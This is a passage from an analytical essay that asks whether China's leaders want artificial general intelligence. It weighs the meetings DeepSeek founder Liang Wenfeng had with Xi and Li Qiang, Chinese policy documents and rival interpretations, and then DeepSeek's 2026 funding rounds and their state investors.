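To show that officials share Liang's aim, the argument also needs the premise that they chose him because they want AGI. Even if they picked him partly for his mission, they might have liked it because it attracts talented young researchers or makes Chinese technology look ambitious, without caring whether he succeeds.

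Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a research organisation in Chicago, made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. She wrote in DigiChina that Chinese policymakers appear "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The invitations fit this claim well, because a government that feared AGI or thought it absurd would have had some reason to keep AGI's best-known Chinese advocate away from Xi.

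### ChinaTalk's Believer and Sceptic

The fullest published version of the argument is an anonymous essay in ChinaTalk from early 2025. The essay is a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Sceptic, who doubts it.

The Believer starts with the Politburo's call to develop tongyong rengong zhineng in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. China's top leaders had not used the term before. The Believer argues that everyone was then discussing human-level AI, so the leaders must have had it in mind. The Sceptic replies that the Party's newspapers usually explain such announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, a People's Daily article referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. It described systems that can do many kinds of task and said the technology was at an early stage.

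The industry ministry's response also supports the Sceptic's view. The ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. High-Flyer had bought about ten times as many in 2021 with its own money.

The Believer says that DeepSeek changed the situation and that the state gave Liang serious recognition when both Li and Xi met him within weeks. The Sceptic agrees that the meetings were significant but thinks they were about confidence. DeepSeek's sudden rise had raised confidence in the economy, and the state used it to announce that the campaign against technology companies was over. The best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Believer answers that Huawei designs China's AI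 chips. That is true, but Huawei would have been prominent without them because it had survived years of American sanctions.

The Sceptic also compares Liang with Jack Ma. Li Keqiang, then premier, invited Ma to symposiums in 2013 and praised Alibaba for creating jobs, but the company later became a main target of the campaign. The comparison fits Liang's meeting with Li Qiang better than the one with Xi, because the favour that failed to protect Ma came from a premier. The Sceptic says that Liang got only another mention of AI Plus in the work report and some words about large models and AI phones, so he "came out empty-handed" if he had hoped to persuade the premier to pursue AGI.

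Both characters overlook that the premier's staff invited Liang before R1 came out. This weakens the Sceptic's argument slightly more, because Liang could do little for business confidence then. The organisers may have been impressed by DeepSeek's progress towards AGI, but its strong, cheap models would have been reason enough to invite him.

The Believer's strongest evidence on funding is the Bank of China programme, worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The Sceptic points out that this comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year then planned for Stargate, a data centre project for OpenAI. Besides AI models, the bank's money was also meant for robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and small aircraft, and state banks prefer safe borrowers.

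The Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls did not stop them. According to the Sceptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused, because no one with the power to pool them believed in AGI enough to do so. Some of those chips may have been too weak to be much use for training frontier models. Still, pooling the chips it already had would be an obvious first step for a government that urgently wanted AGI.

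The Believer makes a better point about regulation. Baidu had to wait months in 2023 for permission to open its chatbot to the general public, which the Sceptic takes as a sign that China was not racing. The Believer replies that caution is compatible with believing in AGI, and that leaders who did not believe in it would have no reason to worry about its dangers. The reply is sound, but it only supports the view that the leaders think AGI is possible, and it counts against the idea that they are in a hurry.

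ChinaTalk judges, with good reason, that the Sceptic wins, especially on government policy. It adds that the question treats China as a single actor, when founders such as Liang and Yang dream of AGI and policymakers want practical results. However, the arguments date from early 2025, and ChinaTalk warns that they could soon be outdated.

### Johnson's case that AGI is central to Chinese strategy

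Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, uses policy documents to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that AGI has moved since 2017 from a distant research topic to an explicit goal of the state. The paper does not discuss Liang's meetings, but if Johnson is right, China's leaders had already adopted the goal and would naturally want to meet the people pursuing it.

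Johnson argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs in general models and wide use of AI, and that each helps the other. In his view, wide use brings economic growth and legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. He disputes the common view that China is putting long-term development goals ahead of a race to AGI, calling this a false choice. About two weeks earlier, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had taken that view, describing the story of an AGI race as powerful but misleading.

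Johnson quotes much of his evidence in Chinese, so readers can check which passages name AGI and which speak only of AI.

| Passage Johnson cites | What it calls for | Names AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | Mathematical models and theory of "general artificial intelligence" | Yes, as one line of research |
| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | Exploring the "uncharted zones" of AI | No |
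| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | "Exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes |
| Anhui province plan, 2023–2025 | Innovation and development in "general AI" | Yes |
| Shanghai city notice, April 2025 | Work on embodied, brain-inspired and other kinds of AI | Yes, in Johnson's translation |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Winning the advantage in AI | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | "General large models" and models for particular industries | No |
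| State Council opinions on AI Plus, August 2025 | Wide use of AI, including agents | No |

Most of the passages that name AGI come from local documents. The only national one is from the 2017 plan, and Personal Learnings, a site that carries a copy of the newsletter High Capacity, points out that the plan mentions AGI once in passing. Johnson is also inconsistent about the plan, quoting its phrase about general artificial intelligence but later writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". Xi's call for breakthroughs in AI theory would make just as much sense if he wanted better factory robots.

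Johnson's reading of the two documents from the summer of 2025 is the least convincing part of the argument. He takes the ministry's phrase "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy. But the phrase refers to the kind of models companies already sell, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists them separately from AGI.

He also says that the August document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), tied "AGI-linked targets" to 2027, 2030 and 2035. The document sets goals for those years, but they concern how widely people use AI. According to the Chinese text, more than 70% of people are to use new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". China could meet all of these goals with better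 versions of today's products, without building a machine that matches human intellect.

Johnson's argument would be hard to disprove, because he counts policies for spreading AI as part of the pursuit of AGI. A government with no interest in AGI would also build computing centres, subsidise large models and push factories to use them.

His claim that the idea has moved upwards from local governments is stronger. The Politburo's use of the term in 2023, which he left out, would have helped his case. The claim gained further support in March 2026, when the AGI clause in the national Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document, used Chinese wording very close to that of Beijing's city measures from three years earlier.

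The anonymous forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objects that the drafters probably did not grasp what AGI would mean, since it gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. That inference is a little harsh, because five-year plans are long lists and many important things get half a sentence. But AI as a whole appears 52 times in the plan by VandeHei's count, and computing power has its own chapter, so the drafters had room to say more about AGI if they had thought it urgent. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and stresses that the plan's verb is "explore", which is much weaker than "race". Qian's reading fits the documents better than Johnson's title does.

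### How much an invitation can prove

An invitation is weak evidence of the leaders' beliefs because it requires so little of them. An act is stronger evidence of a belief when believers are much more likely to do it than non-believers. A large sacrifice is one thing that can create this difference, because people without the belief are unlikely to make it. An act that reveals belief in this way is called a costly signal.

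The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China. Suppose that, before hearing about the meetings, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the leaders share the AGI ambition. If they share it, they are 80% likely to invite a founder like Liang. If they do not, they are still 70% likely to invite him, because he is successful, patriotic and good for confidence.

Among 100 governments that fit this description, 20 would share the ambition, and 16 of those would invite the founder. Of the other 80, 56 would also invite him. So 16 of the 72 governments that invite him, or about 22%, would share the ambition. The invitation therefore raises the observer's estimate by only about two percentage points.

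Giving one lab an enormous computing cluster for research with no product in sight might be 40% likely if the leaders share the ambition and 10% likely if they do not. Eight of the 20 governments with the ambition would do it, and so would eight of the 80 without it. Half of the governments that did it would share the ambition, so the observer's estimate would rise from 20% to 50%. This act is less likely than an invitation in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence of the ambition.

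In this example, an observer who looks for such an act and does not find it should lower the estimate to about 14%, because 12 of the 84 governments that do not build the cluster share the ambition. The lack of a costly act is stronger evidence here than the invitation.

A habit of inviting one successful AI founder at a time would explain the invitations to Robin Li, Liang, Yan and Yang, so they are not independent evidence. With the same numbers, four independent invitations would raise the estimate from 20% to about 30%.

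The result depends on the 70% figure. If a government without an AGI ambition would rarely invite a founder like Liang, the meetings would be much stronger evidence that China's leaders have one. But it is hard to believe such invitations would be rare, because the premier habitually hears from one prominent person in each field.

### What the argument predicts

If the leaders share the ambition in one of the stronger senses, the state should later have acted in ways that a government interested only in useful AI would not have. ChinaTalk said to watch for the government or major investors pooling resources on a radical scale, and for a change of tone in public statements.

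Large, long-term state funding for a few frontier labs, with no requirement to produce applications, would be the clearest financial sign of a shared AGI ambition. General spending on AI would be weak evidence even if some of it reached AGI research, because the leaders may be funding that research without having decided to. Qian reports that state-backed labs already justify such research by fitting it into the AI Plus programme. One of them, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, announced in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. An American lab might well call that a step towards AI that improves itself, but the institute presented it in terms of AI Plus adoption goals.

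If the argument is right, the state would gather scattered chips into very large clusters and give frontier labs first use of them. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years would also want Chinese labs to have the best processors immediately, including Nvidia's wherever the labs could still buy them. If they cared more about self-reliance, they would push the labs towards Chinese chips even if this slowed research. This period is a good test of the argument because the two aims conflict only while Chinese chips are worse.

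A government that wanted China to develop AGI first would not let DeepSeek publish its best models and training methods for American labs to study, and it would keep leading researchers from taking their knowledge abroad. Such secrecy would only weakly support the argument, since governments also protect valuable commercial technology. Continued publication of the best Chinese models would be stronger evidence against it.

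Johnson's own forecasts are less useful for distinguishing the two readings. He expected more detailed targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents, together with strict political control, and later new national programmes to run large models throughout the economy and public services. A government that only wanted to spread AI would do most of this too. The exception is capability targets, which would be good evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI if the state set them for its labs well beyond what factories and hospitals needed.

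## The argument that leaders value the labs for other reasons

Other observers think China's leaders met the founders for more ordinary reasons that don't require a belief in AGI. They repeatedly cite four motives, often without distinguishing them, though each would lead to a somewhat different guest list.

| Motive | What the leader wants | Whom that leader would invite |
|---|---|---|
| Business confidence | Private owners and investors who feel safe enough to invest and hire | Famous founders and big employers from many industries, including people the state once punished |
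| National prestige | Admiration for Chinese achievements, at home and abroad | People who have recently beaten foreign rivals, with plenty of publicity |
| Self-reliance | A China that can manage without technology the United States could cut off | Makers of chips and other products that are hard to replace, and companies under sanctions |
| Diffusion | Wide use of AI that already works | Makers of robots and cheap models, cloud companies, and organisations that use AI |

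Guest lists are rough evidence of leaders' motives, because the press never identified all of Xi's guests and one successful company can serve all four purposes.

### Business confidence

Xi's meeting fits this motive well. His speech was mostly about loans, unpaid bills and arbitrary fines, and CGTN's *President Xi meets private entrepreneurs, injecting confidence into private sector* (2025) states the purpose in its headline. The guests also included a feed producer, a maker of infant formula and a pig farmer, whom Xi would not have needed if he had only wanted to discuss advanced technology.

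RIETI explains the food companies' presence differently. It groups them with Qi Anxin, a cybersecurity company that also attended, as evidence of concern for national security, which in China includes a safe food supply. Both explanations are plausible for a pig farmer. Security and technology make it much harder to explain the presence of Jack Ma, who was useful as a guest mainly because the state had once humbled him.

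The absence of JD.com's founder fits this argument less well. JD.com is among China's largest private employers, so a leader who wanted to reassure as many businesses as possible would have had good reason to invite him.

Business confidence explains much less about Li Qiang's symposiums. In January 2025 Liang and the robot maker Wei Hongxing were the only private entrepreneurs among the nine speakers, and in January 2026 Yan Junjie was the only one. A premier who wanted to reassure private business would have invited more of them. Liang was also almost unknown to investors when the organisers chose him. Yan was a better choice for reassuring business. MiniMax had just listed in Hong Kong, and after what had happened to Ant and Didi, his invitation signalled to other founders that going public was safe again.

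*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, argues that policy since 2017 has depended on how strong the leaders think Chinese technology is and how well the economy is doing. The state tightened its control of technology companies from 2020, when both looked strong, and loosened it after ChatGPT, when both looked weak. R1 broke this pattern because Chinese AI now looked strong while the economy was still weak. In the first quarter of 2025, when Liang met both leaders, venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half from a year earlier.

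If Singer and Sheehan are right, the leaders needed to be friendly to AI founders whatever they thought of AGI. They also had reason to pay attention to founders they might want to control. In the past, leaders were readier to impose controls when they felt technologically secure, so a founder who gets access to policymakers can expect closer supervision too. This pattern is based on just three earlier periods, and the paper mentions the invitations only in passing. It is better evidence about the pressures on the government than about why anyone chose Liang.

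### National prestige

Singer and Sheehan also describe the leaders' own renewed faith in Chinese technology. This faith is closer to pride than to business confidence, and it would lead the leaders to invite different guests, namely people who have won something.

The premier's January symposiums always include a few people known for their success, such as the gymnast Zou Jingyuan, who spoke in 2025, and the badminton player Shi Yuqi, who spoke in 2026. MiniMax, which has many foreign customers, is a similar kind of success. At Xi's meeting, Huawei had survived American sanctions, and Unitree's robots had danced on the state broadcaster's New Year gala three weeks earlier. Liang also fits this pattern, though better in February than in January, when he was little known outside the industry.

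Singer and Graham (2025) go further in *To China, DeepSeek is More Than an App*, writing that Beijing believes DeepSeek will reduce its reliance on Western technology and prepare the way for an AI industry that could challenge American leadership, both commercially and militarily. (This is Peter Singer of the think tank New America, not Scott Singer of Carnegie.) But they are writing about how the Chinese military views DeepSeek, which is only indirect evidence of why civilian officials invited its founder.

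Prestige is hard to defend as the main motive because admiration depends on publicity, and state media did little to publicise Liang's part in either meeting. Officials may have thought that foreign newspapers were already giving him enough attention. Still, if the propaganda department had wanted to show off Liang after he alarmed Wall Street, it could have given him a speaking part.

### Self-reliance

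Xi's choice of speakers is the best evidence that leaders value the labs for self-reliance. The speakers included the heads of Huawei and Will Semiconductor, although Will's chips are mostly camera sensors rather than AI processors. Both companies make products that China would otherwise have to import, which would explain their inclusion even if Xi had no interest in AGI.

RIETI's analysis is the main published attempt to explain Liang's presence in the same way. According to the analysis, the meeting was meant to make entrepreneurs more willing to invest and to show that private companies lead innovation in hard tech. It connects the second purpose with tighter American technology controls, unstable supply chains, and older industrial plans such as Made in China 2025. It argues that Liang belongs on the list because DeepSeek sharply reduced the cost of developing large language models and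 so played an important role in China's pursuit of self-reliance.

The argument about cost is reasonable, because a chip ban does less harm to a lab that can train a good model with fewer chips. DeepSeek still needed Nvidia's chips, but independence in models is valuable even without independence in chips. RIETI goes too far when it concludes from Liang's attendance that the government has made AI a core part of national strategy. The conclusion may well be true, but Liang was one of 31 guests and did not speak, so his attendance does not establish it.

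Li's speaker lists support the argument less. None of the 18 speakers at his two January symposiums came from a chip company. The closest match is Li Jun of the server maker Sugon, who spoke in July 2026.

The state's spending and planning on chips reveal more about its priorities than the guest lists do. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. The state supports makers of almost every kind of chipmaking machine, and Huawei coordinates much of the work. Chinese companies had nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against American export controls. The Chinese state acts this way when it considers a technology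 urgent, and it has no publicly known programme on that scale for AGI.

### Diffusion

Specialists on Chinese AI policy cite diffusion most often as the motive. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel that spring. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what American labs were predicting, he would find even a slight American lead nearly intolerable. He asked why that lead had not already done more to destabilise relations between the two countries.

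Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers are competing instead over how fast they can build AI into their economy. His main evidence is the Politburo's study session in April 2025, which CCTV's evening news headline summed up as a call for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Xi talked about China's data, its complete range of industries and its huge market, and he wanted AI to upgrade traditional industries. He named tax incentives, government purchasing, open access to facilities and AI education in schools as policy tools.

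Rinehart also quotes a ChinaTalk account of the legislature's 2024 session. Some delegates had supported a national push for AGI the year before, but by 2024 most considered AGI a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation. The account predates R1, so it is less useful for 2025. The Politburo session is better evidence, though the headline puts self-reliance before applications, so it supports the third motive as much as the fourth.

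R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, made the same contrast in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He said American labs are "chasing the prize" while China's government and labs are chasing the application. But he also said that racing is more deeply built into the Chinese side than the American one.

A leader who cared most about diffusion would have invited mainly companies that sell or use AI on a large scale. The premier's lists partly match this. Two robotics specialists spoke in January 2025, the heads of State Grid and a large Beijing hospital spoke in January 2026, and the machinery maker Shandong Heavy Industry attended in July 2026. But hospitals were represented at these symposiums long before anyone talked about AI Plus, and State Grid would be an obvious guest at any discussion of a five-year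 plan.

It is less obvious why such a leader would pick Liang, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had far more customers. The most likely reason is that V2 set off a price war, which made AI cheaper even for Chinese businesses that never used DeepSeek and came early enough to explain the January invitation. Open weights also helped. Singer and Sheehan point out that no province could afford to train its own frontier model, but any province can build local services on a free one. They mention doctors using DeepSeek to help plan treatment and officials using it in searches for missing people.

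Moonshot is a harder case because its chatbot has little to do with the premier's call for more AI in factories. The premier may have wanted Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, to hear that call.

### Why Chan thinks Beijing is not focused on AGI

These motives explain why leaders would want the labs around, but not why leaders who take AI so seriously would care little about AGI, its most ambitious goal. Chan's essay *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026) gives three reasons.

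First, Chan thinks people in China are less sure that today's methods will lead to AGI, or will do so soon. American executives predict that AI will automate office work within a few years. Chinese policy documents set dates for adopting AI but none for a sudden leap in its abilities. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, but Chan calls this a rare exception.

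Second, Chinese discussions of AGI lack the American fear that whoever reaches it first wins everything. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as chief AI scientist, told the AGI-Next summit that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, recalled that the internet started in the United States and that China caught up through services such as WeChat.

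Third, policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. AI Plus resembles Internet Plus, a programme from 2015 that encouraged every industry to go online. Nobody "won" the internet, as Chan puts it, but countries differed in how much they got out of it.

The third reason has the best official support, because the adoption targets of AI Plus follow directly from it. The first has weakened since Chan wrote. A month later, the Five-Year Plan named AGI as something to explore, and in November 2026 Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion". The second rests on what scientists said at a conference, and officials may not agree with them. Even if they do, a leader who thinks China can copy an American breakthrough within a year might want AGI very much and still wait for OpenAI to pay for the research. That would answer Krejsa's question just as well as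 Rinehart's explanation does.

Chan argues that official texts seem to use tongyong rengong zhineng to mean general-purpose AI, but his own evidence leaves this reading open to challenge. He quotes the People's Daily article that followed the Politburo's use of the term in 2023. The quoted passage equates the term with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as a person does and solves new problems creatively, which is much closer to Liang's meaning than to a better chatbot. However, the article's example is a more modest system that combines text, images and speech, so the article may be describing an ordinary product in grand terms.

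Chan has since stated his view more firmly, telling Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers and calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the podcast. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, is more cautious. It concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Given the Five-Year Plan and Qiushi's warning, the report's description is now the more accurate of the two.

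### Whether ordinary motives rule out AGI

All four motives are compatible with wanting AGI. A premier can want cheap AI in factories this year and a machine that does most intellectual work in ten years, just as Liang sells access to his current models while he tries to build something better. If an invitation has an ordinary explanation, it is weaker evidence that the leaders want AGI, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

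Some Chinese programmes make diffusion and AGI hard to separate even in principle. In a report on AI development in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, CSET describes how exposing AI to real-world problems there supports China's progress towards general AI. To researchers who believe that intelligence comes from dealing with the physical world, a factory robot is both a useful product and an experiment. CSET's claim is easier to assess than Johnson's similar one about national strategy because it concerns particular projects in one city.

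The goals do compete in one respect, because both need processors and China is short of them. A processor running a model for a hospital cannot train a new one at the same time, so officials who want both have to decide which use gets the chips.

Official silence about AGI is weak evidence too. Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, discussed the AI Plus document of August 2025 on a panel that appears in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said that it contains nothing about AGI or chips because it is about adoption, and that this did not mean the government failed to understand their importance. He was slightly wrong about chips, which get a short clause, but anyone who judged the state's interest in chips by that clause would miss one of its largest industrial programmes.

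Likewise, nobody concludes from Xi's published speech to the entrepreneurs that he has no interest in AI.

Chan is right that silence about AGI is more informative when it recurs in documents that set targets and budgets, because little is likely to be done about a goal that has neither. He also has a good answer to the suggestion that Beijing has a secret programme. Officials who wanted to conceal an interest in AGI would presumably stop founders from talking about it and would not let institutes advertise it in their names. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded by Song-Chun Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, openly pursues AGI through brain-inspired methods. Chongqing has a state institute with a similar name, and the University of Science and Technology of China has just opened an AGI research centre.

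But public money already goes to AGI research at the same institutes, whatever the leaders believe. The most serious objection to the argument is that motives may matter less than they seem to. A government that wants Chinese models to match American ones, out of pride or fear of being cut off, has to support work on reasoning, agents and continual learning, which Liang calls the road to AGI. An official could fund the same work in the name of AI Plus or self-reliance.

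The motives would lead to different decisions once current models were good enough for factories, hospitals and offices. A government interested only in diffusion could then stop paying for more capable ones. One that cared about prestige or self-reliance would keep paying for as long as American models kept improving, and so might follow the United States to AGI without having chosen it as a goal. Only a government that wanted AGI for itself would pay to surpass American models without customer demand.

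### What the argument predicts

If ordinary motives explain the meetings, the labs should have received the same kind of help as other important companies. The four motives differ in the details and conflict in places.

A government concerned with business confidence would help private companies in general, with easier loans, quicker stock market listings and protection from local officials. DeepSeek would get little help that other private companies, such as battery makers, did not. If Singer and Sheehan are right about the cycle, this friendliness would also fade once the economy recovered.

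If leaders value the labs for the prestige of winning, their attention would shift to another lab when it overtook DeepSeek. They would also try to stop the leading company from moving abroad or selling itself to foreigners.

If the goal were self-reliance, officials would press the labs to use Chinese chips and would guard the labs' staff and methods. Such secrecy conflicts with diffusion, because a government that wants everyone to use Chinese AI would encourage the labs to keep giving their models away. It would also spend on adoption and shared computing centres, and judge the labs by how widely people used their products.

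Chan looks for signs of a race to AGI in the three areas that the opposing argument covers: imports of Nvidia chips, central control of computing power and limits on publishing models. He saw none when he wrote. He cites Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, who described the planned national computing network as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources. Chan also found no sign that the state was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres.

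Limits on Nvidia imports, his check on chips, would be good evidence that the leaders do not expect AGI within a few years. They would be weak evidence about whether the leaders expect it in fifteen, because leaders who did could sensibly accept slower research now in exchange for a chip industry that nobody can cut off later. Computing power is the more useful check, since even a patient government that wanted AGI would have some reason to give its best labs large clusters for research.

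## How the state has treated DeepSeek and its rivals since the meetings

For more than a year after the two meetings, DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money and sold no shares to outsiders. In April 2026 it began looking for investors. The state could now put a large amount of long-term money into a frontier lab without asking for products in return, as the AGI argument predicts it would.

### The first funding round

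In mid-April, DeepSeek was seeking to raise $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. Within weeks, the Financial Times was reporting a valuation of $45 billion and said the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was in talks to lead the round. Known as the Big Fund, it is the main state vehicle for investing in chip companies.

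DeepSeek closed the round in June with just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The Big Fund did not lead it in the end, but another state body, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invested about 1 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that his investment would keep him in charge of the company's direction and that he was still committed to AGI.

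DeepSeek completed a second, larger round in October. The table gives the main investors in both.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and related investors | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | about 3.5 |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | about 2.5 |
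| JD.com | 3 | None reported |
| National AI fund (state) | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile (state) | – | about 8 |
| Citic Securities (state) | – | about 8 |
| Fund linked to China Life (state) | – | about 5 |
| China Telecom (state) | – | about 3 |
| Whole round, including others | just over 50 | 105.5 |

Most of the first-round amounts come from TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The second-round amounts marked "about" are calculated from each investor's registered share of the partnership that holds their money, as published in STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

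The national AI fund supplied only about 2% of the first round, but it got better terms than anyone else. The other investors, who put their money into partnerships that Liang manages, have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The national fund owns its shares directly, can vote and is free to sell.

The state's 1 billion yuan bought less than 0.3% of DeepSeek, too small a stake for its votes to decide anything. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) puts the company's valuation after the round at more than 350 billion yuan. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested indirectly, disclosed the valuation in a stock exchange filing. As a direct shareholder, the state may still learn more about DeepSeek's affairs than the other investors, who received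 little information.

The state can sell its stake years before a battery maker can, which does not look like a long-term commitment to AGI. But the exemption may only reflect the rules that state investors have to follow. STAR Market Daily reports that one state investor missed the second round because its own requirements ruled out investing through such a structure.

The small amount counts against the AGI argument only if the state could have invested more, and Liang may not have wanted it to. Published accounts don't establish whether the Big Fund withdrew or he turned it down. Liang could be selective about investors. In the second round, DeepSeek rejected at least one investor that several funds were competing to bring in, and it told most investors who asked for better terms that there was nothing to negotiate. A government determined to reach AGI could still have offered him something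 he lacked, such as chips.

The business confidence motive explains the outcome more easily. A government that wanted to reassure private owners would let a founder keep control of his company and grow rich. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) put Liang's fortune at $36 billion after the first round, the largest of any founder of an AI model company. Less than six years earlier, the authorities had stopped Jack Ma from listing Ant.

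DeepSeek's rivals were raising money on the stock market. In June 2026 Zhipu was worth $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, by Jiang's figures. Allowing such companies to list is again what we would expect if the leaders wanted to raise business confidence. It is also consistent with wanting AGI, since the labs can spend the proceeds on research, but it requires very little of the state.

### The pause and the second round

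DeepSeek started talks on a second funding round within weeks and suspended them in late July. Fan and Li report that some investors had expected to sign agreements in the coming days, but the company told them verbally that they would not. Their sources said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors in May.

Those remarks included frank comments on China's dependence on Nvidia, so officials may also have disliked the leak. But none of the reports says that they ordered the pause, and it was short. The talks had resumed by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). On this evidence, the pause was Liang's decision and doesn't indicate what the state wants.

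DeepSeek then raised its fundraising target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion and finally to 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The round valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan.

State investors were much more prominent this time. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says the buyers included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. The Chinese technology site Zhidx (2026), summarising The Information's figures, puts their share at 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round. That comes to about 28 billion yuan ($4.3 billion). The registered shares support this figure. The state investors in the table account for about 25 billion yuan, and the investment bank CICC and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC make up most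 of the rest.

Several state companies put billions into DeepSeek and accepted having no votes, even though Liang had told investors that a full turn to commerce was very far off. The investment is the best evidence in DeepSeek's finances for the AGI argument, and it cost far more than inviting Liang to a symposium.

It still falls well short of what the argument predicts, mainly because DeepSeek did not need the state's money. Investors wanted more shares than it was selling, so if China Mobile had not invested, another investor would probably have taken its place and DeepSeek would have done the same research. State funding would reveal more about the leaders' beliefs if it paid for work that private investors considered too risky.

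The state companies also had commercial reasons to invest. Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026). A listing could let investors sell at a profit. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and could offer DeepSeek's models to their customers. STAR Market Daily found that most of the industrial investors were interested in this kind of cooperation. Private investors had similar motives. CATL, for instance, was trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres when it decided to invest, according to The Information.

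The reports also do not describe central leaders telling the state companies to invest. China Mobile's managers could have chosen DeepSeek for the same reasons Tencent's managers did. If central leaders did give such an instruction, the investments would be better evidence of what the leadership wanted, though not necessarily that it wanted AGI.

Self-reliance may also have played a part. Zhidx names SMIC and the memory chip maker CXMT among the investors. Chinese chipmakers benefit if the country's best-known lab designs its models for their products. DeepSeek may have wanted this connection as much as they did. STAR Market Daily reports that the lab preferred investors whose industries fitted its own work.

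*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of visits to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned". It argues that the company's valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and on an expectation of long-term state support. At the time of the visits in July, the known state stake was below 0.3%, so the description was true only in a narrow sense. The stake rose to roughly 5% after the second funding round. Investors may well expect state support, but the state has not publicly promised to cover DeepSeek's costs.

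Graylin and colleagues also report that central and local governments are seeking stakes in start-ups generally. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a supplier that the Chinese state partly owns. If officials want stakes in promising companies of every kind, a stake in DeepSeek is weak evidence that they want AGI.

### Liang's shortage of computing power

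In his May 2026 talk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest ones abroad, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan it was about to raise. He said it could not afford to use the machines even if it managed to assemble them.

Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the number they use largely determines how much computing they need. Li and Wen quote Liang's estimate that the biggest model in the world uses about 800 billion parameters per token, while the biggest Chinese model uses some tens of billions. He said that training a model of the larger size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not including the chips his researchers would need for experiments.

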